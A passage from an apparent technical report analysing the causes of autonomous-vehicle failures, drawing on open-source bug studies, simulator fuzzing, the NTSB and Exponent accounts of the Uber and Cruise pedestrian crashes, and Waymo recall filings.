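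Calibration and hardware drivers, where one would expect sensor interface faults, account for 40 bugs, or 8 percent. This is a poor estimate of how common such faults are, because the study's 13 causes describe the programmer's mistake and not its effect on the sensor data. For example, a wrong timestamp could be counted as an incorrect assignment in the localization code.

The most common cause was an incorrect algorithm (27.86 percent of bugs), meaning faulty logic that a simpler correction could not fix. Fixing one took an average of 104 lines of code. Incorrect algorithms also caused 70 of the 140 driving bugs. Some were presumably conventional software faults and others design errors, but Garcia and colleagues did not separate the two.

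Incorrect configuration was a close second (27.25 percent), but more than half of those bugs caused only build errors. Concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, and misused memory together made up 4.21 percent. Only two of these 21 bugs had a driving symptom.

### The follow-up to 2023

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) classified 1,331 fixes made to the same two projects up to November 2023. This time, the main categories describe what the fix did. Path planning accounted for 22.9 percent of the fixes, and data flow, which covers how values pass from one part of the program to another, for 13.6 percent. Only 2.3 percent concerned the interpretation of sensor data, and 0.3 percent concurrency.

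Planning ranks first mostly because of Autoware, which supplied 993 of the fixes. Path planning made up 27.3 percent of fixes in Autoware but 9.2 percent in Apollo, where the largest category was integrating different modules (12.4 percent). Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Autoware's larger planning module and its greater openness to outside contributors, so the shares partly reflect which parts of the code people chose to work on.

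Among driving-specific fixes, developers most often changed how the car avoids obstacles (98 fixes), stops or parks (88) and handles speed (76). They changed object detection in 29 fixes.

### A red light deleted by mistake

One of the repairs that Chen and colleagues reproduce changes a single variable name. The code keeps two records of the traffic lights ahead. One comes from the car's own perception system and the other from an external source, presumably a radio link to the junction. When a new message arrives, the code checks whether the latest perception message is too old to trust. Slightly simplified, the original read:

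```
if (msg.stamp - latest_perception_msg.stamp > perception_time_tolerance)
    latest_external_msg.signals.clear();
```

The first line correctly detects that the perception data is out of date, but the second line deletes the external signals instead of the old perception signals. The fix replaced `latest_external_msg` with `latest_perception_msg` in the second line.

Suppose the tolerance is one second and a car is approaching a junction at 50 km/h. Its perception system reports a green light and then stalls for five seconds, during which the light turns red. Four seconds into the stall, an external message arrives with the correct colour. The code should delete the outdated green signal, but it deletes the red one. If the planner uses the remaining signal, the car continues towards the junction at the same speed.

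A disengagement report can blame perception for a fault that lies elsewhere. If a car does not stop for a clearly visible red light and the test driver has to brake, the driver would naturally report that the car failed to detect the light, and a researcher would count that as a perception failure. But when an engineer runs the recorded images through the network, it may well recognise the red light every time, in which case training it on more red lights would not prevent a repeat.

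The stall also contributed, since the faulty line runs only when perception data is late. Either preventing the stall or correcting the variable name would have stopped the car, so the single-change test identifies two causes.

Chen and colleagues classified this repair under "environmental adaptability", their category for coping with conditions such as weather, lighting and road surfaces, but the mistake would have the same effect on a clear day. Even researchers who can see the code can give a bug a label that suggests the wrong kind of cause.

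### openpilot

openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, is a Level 2 driver-assistance system that works with more than 120 car models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, summarise a study of 235 openpilot bugs, collected from GitHub and the chat service Discord. The largest group, at 31.48 percent, concerned the interface with different car models. Planning and control accounted for 25.95 percent. The survey gives no separate figure for neural-network bugs, which share the remaining 43 percent with hardware and user-interface bugs, so 43 percent is an upper limit.

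The share of bugs in the car interface reflects how many vehicle types the product supports. A company that fits its system to only one or two types has far fewer interfaces to get wrong.

Some of openpilot's faults do not fit neatly into either category, training data gaps or bugs. In 2017, the system tended to steer slightly to the right. Its developers had trained the network on driving paths that another program reconstructed, partly from a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation. The gyroscope's error changed as the device warmed up, in much the same way on every device, so the reconstructed paths were all skewed in the same direction and the network learned that skew.

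In 2019, cars began to leave their lanes on clearly marked roads in bright daylight. The software that produced the training labels had mistaken sunlight reflected off the bonnet for lane markings, so the trained network detected a line in the middle of the lane. An investigator who looked only at the car would have found a badly trained model, but the developers had to correct the labelling process to fix the problem.

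### Bugs that simulated driving exposes

Repositories contain only the bugs that someone noticed. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) looked for others with DriveFuzz, a program that generates driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator. It varies the route, the weather, the movements of other road users and the position of slippery puddles. If the car crashes, breaks a traffic rule or gets stuck, DriveFuzz records a failure. Otherwise, it scores the driving quality and creates new scenarios from those that produced the worst driving.

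DriveFuzz found 33 new bugs, three of them in CARLA itself. Seventeen of the others were in Autoware and 13 were in Behavior Agent, the rule-based driver built into CARLA. Kim and colleagues traced the cause of each of these 30 bugs by replaying the recording and checking the sensors, perception, planning and vehicle control in turn. They placed 17 bugs in planning, 8 in perception, 4 in vehicle control and 1 in sensing. Twenty-two were logic errors, six were missing features and two were bad settings. By publication, developers had confirmed eight of the 30.

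Several of the perception bugs were unrelated to what a network had learned. For example, Autoware detected traffic lights and stop signs, but a software error kept it from matching them to their identifying tags, so the car did not respond. A passenger could not tell this failure from one caused by a network that had never learned to recognise stop signs.

Bugs in two modules caused another Autoware crash. Perception measured the distance to an obstacle from the centre of the car, and planning ignored the car's width and length. This did no harm on a straight road, but when the car turned at a junction partly blocked by a stationary vehicle, the edge of its bumper clipped the vehicle. The crash happened only if the stationary vehicle was within a particular 66-centimetre range, and a test of either module alone could easily have missed it.

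The missing features are better described as design errors than malfunctions. Neither system tried to avoid vehicles approaching from the side or from behind, even though Autoware's lidar covers all directions and its perception software had detected those vehicles.

Kim and colleagues attributed none of the 30 bugs to training data, but this is weak evidence of how common training data gaps are. Behavior Agent follows hand-written rules, so it could not have had a training data gap. CARLA's streets also vary far less visually than real ones, so a trained detector has fewer chances to encounter something unfamiliar.

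Later simulator tests have found more planning faults. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a case in which a car running Apollo stopped at a stop sign and never moved again. Apollo stops the car by placing an imaginary wall in front of it and removes the wall when the car may go. A failed lane change made the system calculate a new route, which erased its planning history. Because the front of the car had already crossed the stop line, the software then treated the situation as ordinary lane-following, and the lane-following code could not handle the wall.

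*Txt2Sce* (2025) found a similar mismatch in Autoware. When the car started in the opposite lane, the program that plans the whole route and the one that plans the next stretch identified the paths differently, and the system failed to start.

### Misleading symptoms

In these examples, the faulty code is often some distance from the function that appears to fail. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes another case from Apollo, in which a car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although there was enough room to overtake. The prediction module had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would move into the car's path. The planner responded reasonably to that prediction, which made it look overcautious. Finding the error meant searching more than 29,000 lines of code in the prediction module, which mixes geometry and map queries with machine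 learning.

Commercial code is harder to study, but Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, examined 12 past incidents in the software of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. They chose the incidents for variety, so the sample cannot show which causes are common, but it does show how far a reported symptom can be from the cause.

In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeat runs it drove onto the ramp. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, so the person who reported the problem blamed the speed control. The fault was actually in a rule that turned on the search for undriveable terrain only below a certain speed. Each time the truck went slightly too fast, the search turned off and the software stopped detecting the edge. The developers fixed this by making the rule tolerate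 brief changes in speed.

Engineers may also disagree about a bug's cause even when they know how it was fixed. Seegers and colleagues asked two members of the driving-software team to compare AI-generated explanations of the 12 incidents with the actual fixes. One engineer found a correct explanation in nine cases, the other in four. Researchers who sort hundreds of bugs into categories make similar judgements, usually with less knowledge of the code.

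### Why repositories and road reports disagree

Silva and colleagues used a language model to classify crash reports, and it attributed them to perception more than eight times as often as to planning. Code repositories, however, contain more bugs in planning than in perception. These results are compatible because the first is a count of crash reports and the second is a count of bugs.

Crash and disengagement studies count events on the road, whereas repository studies count code repairs. A detector that misses one cyclist in 10,000 could cause hundreds of takeovers across a large fleet without anyone changing the code. A planning bug that a developer finds in simulation and fixes before it reaches the road appears only in the repository count.

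Training problems are also hard to find in repositories. When engineers retrain a network, the repository may show only a new file of numerical weights. A pull request titled "Update detection model" contains none of the words that Garcia and colleagues searched for. Their list of causes also has no entry for training data; its "Data" category covers mistakes such as wrongly defined data structures.

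Some of the repairs counted under planning may also work around a neural network's mistakes. Tang and colleagues cite a study of Apollo's 28 neural networks, which found that ordinary code filters out the networks' invalid results and compensates for imperfect ones.

Chen and colleagues also kept only fixes that changed a single file, to avoid mixing several bugs in one pull request. This probably removes many faults that arise between modules. One of the 12 Volvo fixes changed 17 files and would not have qualified. The filter does not exclude every such fault, since Seegers and colleagues cite a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often involved several components even when the repair changed only one file.

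Many of the remaining entries, such as mistakes in the installation manual, would never require a driver to take over. Configuration and documentation errors make up 37 percent of the bugs in the 2020 study. The 140 driving bugs are a fairer comparison, and planning's share of those is even larger, so configuration and documentation errors do not explain planning's lead.

Concurrency errors may be undercounted. Garcia and colleagues infer that these errors are probably rare because developers seldom report them. But a concurrency error may appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and a developer who can't reproduce a failure may never identify the error that caused it. Some sensor timing faults are also intermittent.

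It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to robotaxis. Operators such as Waymo do not publish their repair histories, and their software has driven far more on public roads than most open-source code. That driving should have helped developers find and fix many simple bugs, but it also exposes the software to a larger number of rare situations. Apollo and Autoware have the same basic architecture, yet path planning's share of repairs differed between them by a factor of three, so there is little reason to expect a commercial fleet to match either.

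## What caused the Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes?

Public technical accounts of two pedestrian crashes give timelines precise to fractions of a second. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her.

### Tempe: six seconds of changing labels

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system was travelling along Mill Avenue at about 45 miles per hour. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene.

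Uber gave the car's data to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her until the crash and recorded no sensor or system failures.

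The software first went wrong in predicting where the pedestrian would go. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually used the label to assign a goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It then predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

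| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
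| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward.

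A simple straight-line forecast would have done better than Uber's system did. By 4.2 seconds before impact, the system had been tracking the pedestrian for 1.4 seconds, long enough for a person to walk about 2 metres. Extending that movement would have put her in the car's path. The car was still about 80 metres away and could have stopped in 67 metres by braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared.

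### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate of change in braking) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber added the delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

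After the delay, the software braked hard only if braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and already could not stop within the limits, so it would have sounded the alert and slowed gradually one second earlier than it did. If Uber had also let it brake to soften a collision, the jerk limit would have delayed full braking by up to 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour, compared with about 17 if braking of 7 metres per second squared had been available at once.

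The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Braking began only 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

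### Which of the five causes apply in Tempe?

| Contributing factor | Cause | Would more training data have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that kept changing | Probably a training data gap, possibly a learned shortcut | Perhaps |
| Loss of earlier positions at each change | Design error | No |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Design error | No |
| One-second delay and limits on braking | Design error | No |
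| Factory braking switched off | Design error | No |

The cause of the changing labels is the least certain. The NTSB attributed them partly to a design that did not account for jaywalking and partly to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If a trained model assigned the labels, it may have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles across a road at night. It could also have learned to expect pedestrians only near crosswalks. The public evidence fits either explanation.

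More training examples could have prevented the Uber crash if they had led the software to consistently label the woman a pedestrian, because it could then have predicted her path from her movement. A consistent but wrong label would probably not have been enough. When the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

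More driving would not have added the missing goal. Uber's cars had already travelled this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported meeting jaywalkers and had been trained to expect them. Even if a trained model chose among the goals, more examples could not have taught it to choose a goal the software did not include.

Keeping Volvo's braking active has the best evidence of any single change to the car, because Volvo simulated it separately. It would have required further engineering but was feasible, since Uber later changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on a way to prioritise braking commands. Having the software keep Herzberg's earlier positions might not have been enough, because it would still have treated objects classified as "other" as stationary.

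Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But it included several corrections and six months of other development, so the simulation does not show which correction was sufficient.

### The operator and Uber's safety culture

The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin an adequate response.

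Visual Expert, a human factors website, disputes this conclusion, noting that the NTSB itself described how badly people monitor reliable automation and how Uber had put the operator in that position. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture as contributing factors, so the disagreement is mainly about which failure to rank first.

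Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death but would not have fixed Uber's poor labels, predictions and braking rules.

### San Francisco: the first impact

The public account of the Cruise crash comes from two firms the company hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports but redacted much of Exponent's. Stanford CIS (2024), from the Center for Internet and Society, warns of these redactions and describes Exponent as known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports'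 timelines and criticises some of their conclusions.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan to its left moved off from a traffic light. A pedestrian began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from impact with the Cruise car | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
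| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops after running over her | 0 mph |
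| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over | Reaches 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) | 0 mph |

The Cruise car correctly labelled and tracked the pedestrian from 38 seconds before impact. Its learned prediction model forecast that she would leave the car's lane in time, which she did. Because of that forecast, the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. Koopman argues that this acceleration may have broken a California rule on driving near pedestrians in crosswalks.

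The predictions were also good enough to show, about 4.8 seconds before impact, that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. But according to Exponent, the planner considered only whether either one's path conflicted with the Cruise car's own, not what might happen if the other two collided.

After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because it detected something in the space ahead, not because it recognised a person.

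### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment, about 6.55 metres ahead, so a car that waited until then to respond would have had to brake instantly to avoid her. Braking later, but before impact, could still have reduced the speed at which the car hit her.

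Exponent also concluded that the impact might have been unavoidable even if the Cruise car's system had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings, in which the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, leaving more than two seconds to start braking.

The conclusion is more convincing for a human driver than for a computer, which can react much faster. Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to stop. A driver would therefore need at least 3.1 seconds from the first collision, but would have had only 2.9.

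The Cruise car would have had more room to stop if it had driven more cautiously near the pedestrian. If it had stayed at 13.5 miles per hour after she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of impact when she landed, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. It could have stopped in about 6 metres, assuming half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared. The car could have followed a rule to stay slow near a pedestrian without predicting exactly where the Nissan would throw her.

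### Why the car moved again

The car's collision software based its response partly on the direction of the impact. After a sufficiently severe frontal collision, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The software classified this collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over in the outermost lane.

The software determined the direction of the collision from the tracked positions of objects just before impact. These positions came from lidar sensors, but the pedestrian was low on the ground and mostly hidden from them, with only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision.

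The Cruise car had been stationary for about a twentieth of a second when it started moving again to find an acceptable place to stop. It was already in the outermost lane, and apparently could have stayed there if its stored map had labeled the edge of that lane correctly.

A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the pullover. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. It stopped the car after one wheel turned by a different amount from the others, which it treated as a loss of driving capability. Koopman cites an estimate that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

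Exponent found that the root cause of the second movement was the software mistaking a frontal collision for a side collision, and it identified the map error as a contributing factor. Under the single-change test, both are root causes. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had recognised a frontal collision, and with a correct map it would already have met the requirement to stop in the outermost lane. A rule to stay still until remote staff had checked the scene would also have prevented the dragging. The staff connected within about five seconds of impact, when the pullover had already begun.

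*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers Cruise's recall of the software on 950 vehicles. It states that an update to the collision software would have kept the car stationary, and it lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". The update addressed how the car responds after a collision, not how fast it should drive near pedestrians.

### Which of the five causes apply in San Francisco?

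| Contributing factor | Cause | Would more training data have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration near the pedestrian | Design error, assuming that hand-written rules set the speed | No |
| No response to the likely collision in the next lane | Probably a design error | Not by itself |
| Poor tracking of the tumbling pedestrian | Probably a training data gap | Perhaps |
| Frontal collision recorded as a side collision | Design error, made worse by the sensors' limited view | Not reliably |
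| Wrong label on the map | Conventional software fault | No |
| Pullover without a check for anyone under the car | Design error | No |

These assignments depend on how Cruise built each component, which the redacted report does not fully describe. For example, if a trained planner chose the acceleration, it might have learned from crossings in which pedestrians kept walking and nothing went wrong. A larger dataset with more crossings in which pedestrians stopped partway could then have helped.

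A training data gap is a more plausible explanation in the case of the tumbling pedestrian, because few recordings would show a person in that position. Staged or simulated collisions could supply more examples, and a model might learn from them to make better use of the cameras, but they could not restore the lidar's view of someone hidden by the car.

The car pulled over because it misjudged the pedestrian's position, and better labels for her would not have prevented this. Exponent found that the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person, so the missing label did not affect its response. More training might have improved the position estimate, but a rule for uncertain cases would also have prevented the pullover, since the software had detected a collision with a possible person.

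The map error is a configuration error rather than a training data gap because the car used the map directly as it drove, and correcting the entry would require no retraining. Exponent reported no evidence of software faults that could have contributed to the crash, but it apparently used "fault" more narrowly than the five-cause scheme does. Repeating its conclusion without mentioning the map error would make the crash look free of conventional mistakes.

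### Cruise's handling of the evidence

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's failures in disclosing the crash on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. These findings do not explain why Cruise's software failed. Neither Quinn Emanuel nor Exponent assessed the company's wider safety processes.

Koopman argues that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have stopped it from moving again. He also suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. That explanation is plausible, but he infers it from the circumstances rather than from a record of the decision.

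Cruise's disclosure failures still matter for research on causes. Its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, which it disclosed only in the 30-day report. A researcher using the earlier reports would have learned that another driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, but nothing about the misjudged collision or the incorrect map.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2024).

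NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). It closed the case because Cruise had issued the recall and no longer had any vehicles running its system on public roads. The agency did not settle whether the cars should have approached pedestrians more slowly.

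### Do these crashes represent later fleets?

One objection is that both cars were prototypes, so their mistakes are weak evidence about later driverless fleets. This objection is strong for Uber, because the NTSB repeatedly describes Uber's system as developmental and the company relied on a human operator to compensate for known limitations. By December 2018, Uber had also changed how the software predicted jaywalkers' paths, kept their earlier positions and handled emergencies.

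The argument that such faults are typical of a prototype is weaker for Cruise, which had charged passengers for driverless rides since June 2022 and whose cars had driven more than five million miles. The company's view that the crash was extremely rare does not show that the map error or the collision rules were typical of a prototype.

Newer systems with learned planners may avoid some of these failures because a planner that does not depend on a fixed list of goals can, in principle, predict that someone will cross at any point along a road. Such a planner could still lose track of a person or make a poor decision after a collision, and engineers may still write the rules for the vehicle's response to a collision.

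A Waymo responded differently after a more recent crash in Santa Monica, California, where it hit a student, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb after a remote worker gave it directions. Koopman recommends this sequence, but the student was not trapped under the car, so the crash did not test how Waymo's system handles the situation that Cruise's system misidentified. The NTSB is still investigating the cause of the crash.

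The NTSB's report on Uber and Exponent's report on Cruise may make design errors look more common than they are. Investigators can find a one-second delay by reading a specification, but they need the model and its training data to find a training data gap. The NTSB did not establish why Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, and Cruise redacted much of Exponent's description of its perception software.

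## What do robotaxi recalls show about causes?

Only a few robotaxi crashes have a detailed public investigation. Recalls cover more failures, because US law requires a vehicle manufacturer to notify NHTSA whenever it decides that a defect is related to safety, even if the defect has injured nobody. Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. Robotaxi recalls seldom involve taking cars to a garage, because the company usually owns the fleet and sends new software to its cars, often weeks before it files the paperwork.

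### What a recall filing contains

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists what a recall filing must contain, with no separate item for the cause of the defect. The manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles, estimate how many have the defect, and describe the defect, the risk and the remedy. It must also give a chronology of the events that led it to decide that the defect was a safety matter, and file within five working days of that decision.

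NHTSA's recall reporting form has a heading called "Description of the cause". In six filings between February 2024 and July 2026, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", three times and left the space empty three times. NHTSA seems to accept this. When it replied to a recall over flooded roads, the agency demanded an amended report because Waymo had not yet described the final remedy, but it did not ask for the cause (NHTSA, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

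Evidence about causes therefore has to come from other parts of the filings, mainly Waymo's own descriptions of the defect and the fix. Some of these are precise enough to identify a mechanism, but others would fit several of the five causes.

### A towed pickup, a bus and a utility pole

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right. A Waymo approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the pickup too. Neither collision injured anyone.

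Waymo's software incorrectly predicted the motion of a pickup that was being towed backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the problem arises when the wheels on a towed vehicle's rearmost axle are turned. A pickup towed backwards with its rear end lifted rolls on its front wheels, and if those wheels point to one side, it never swings into line behind the tow truck. At an angle of 15 degrees, the far end of a 5.5-metre pickup stays about 1.4 metres off to the side.

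If a trained model made the prediction, the most plausible cause is a training data gap, because vehicles seldom point one way and travel steadily in another. If a hand-written formula for vehicle motion made it, the cause was a design error. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024), which draws on a Waymo blog post, reports that both cars had first misinterpreted their camera data. If so, the first error was in perception, although the filing mentions only prediction. The second collision is not independent evidence of how often the failure happens, because both cars ran software with the same defect and met the same pickup.

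Earlier that year, in March 2023, a driverless Cruise car had run into the back of another unusual vehicle, an articulated bus, in San Francisco. Semiconductor Engineering's *Designing Crash-Proof Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Cruise recalled 300 robotaxis over the crash and updated their software. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, explained that the car braked too late because its software had made a wrong prediction about the bus.

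An articulated bus has a joint in the middle, so its two sections can point in different directions. Software that treats the bus as one rigid body can predict the path of one section correctly and the other wrongly. Vogt said Cruise's cars had driven more than 1 million miles with no other collision of this kind. That rarity is equally consistent with a training data gap and a design error, since a wrong hand-written assumption about buses can also go unnoticed for that long.

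Waymo's second recall gives a clearer view of the mechanism. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the car's map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface.
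- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The damage score presumably estimates how harmful it would be to hit an object. A car needs something like it to avoid braking hard for a plastic bag. Giving a utility pole a low score is a serious mistake, but the filing does not show whether a trained model or a hand-written rule produced the score.

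The map error is easier to classify. Waymo wrote that it was updating the map so that it "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which implies that the old map did not. This is a conventional software fault, like the map error in Cruise's pedestrian crash. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. According to its list of conditions, either correction would have prevented the crash, so the crash has two causes under the single-change test.

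### Chains and gates

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions when it questioned the company in May 2024, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed collisions with objects such as chains to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. That explanation covers almost every possible cause. A chain is hard to detect with any sensor. Lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a thin chain can hang between two of them and return very little light. A network might also have seen too few chains in training. Or the car might have detected the chain correctly and then applied a rule that treated thin objects as harmless.

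NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes the problem as a failure to detect thin objects. Waymo's own description is broader and leaves open the possibility that some of the cars detected the barrier and hit it anyway. The filing's account of the remedy does not show whether this happened, because it mentions only a software update that "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

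The update reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, but Waymo did not file the recall until May 2025, after long discussions with NHTSA. The five-day filing deadline starts when the company decides that a defect is a safety matter, and Waymo's Safety Board made that decision on 1 May.

### Why stopped cars drove past school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* notes. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, facing the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting children off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing close to the children, and drove off along the other side past the extended stop arm.

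NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the most specific account of a mechanism in any of these Waymo filings. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and this feature had caused no known problem of this kind. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

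The filing does not explain why the new method had this effect. It may have predicted more often that the bus was about to pull away. Whatever the reason, the failure is easiest to understand as a conflict between two instructions:

1. Stay stopped while the school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. Move if you are blocking a priority vehicle.

Which instruction took precedence mattered only when the software classified the car as blocking a bus that was loading children. The new predictions triggered both instructions at once, and the second took precedence. An engineer who tested only the prediction method or only the priority feature could easily have found nothing wrong.

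Waymo's fix reordered the car's instructions so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Going back to the old prediction method would probably also have stopped the behaviour, so the single-change test again points to two causes. The order of the instructions is the better choice for the root cause, because a car may not pass the bus now even if it correctly predicts that the bus will leave in three seconds. More training data might have made the conflict rarer, but it would not have changed the order. The most plausible cause is therefore a design error that a change elsewhere in the software exposed.

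Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company began sending out a fix on 5 November, ahead of its normal schedule, and finished on 17 November. It linked the defect to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

### The violations that continued

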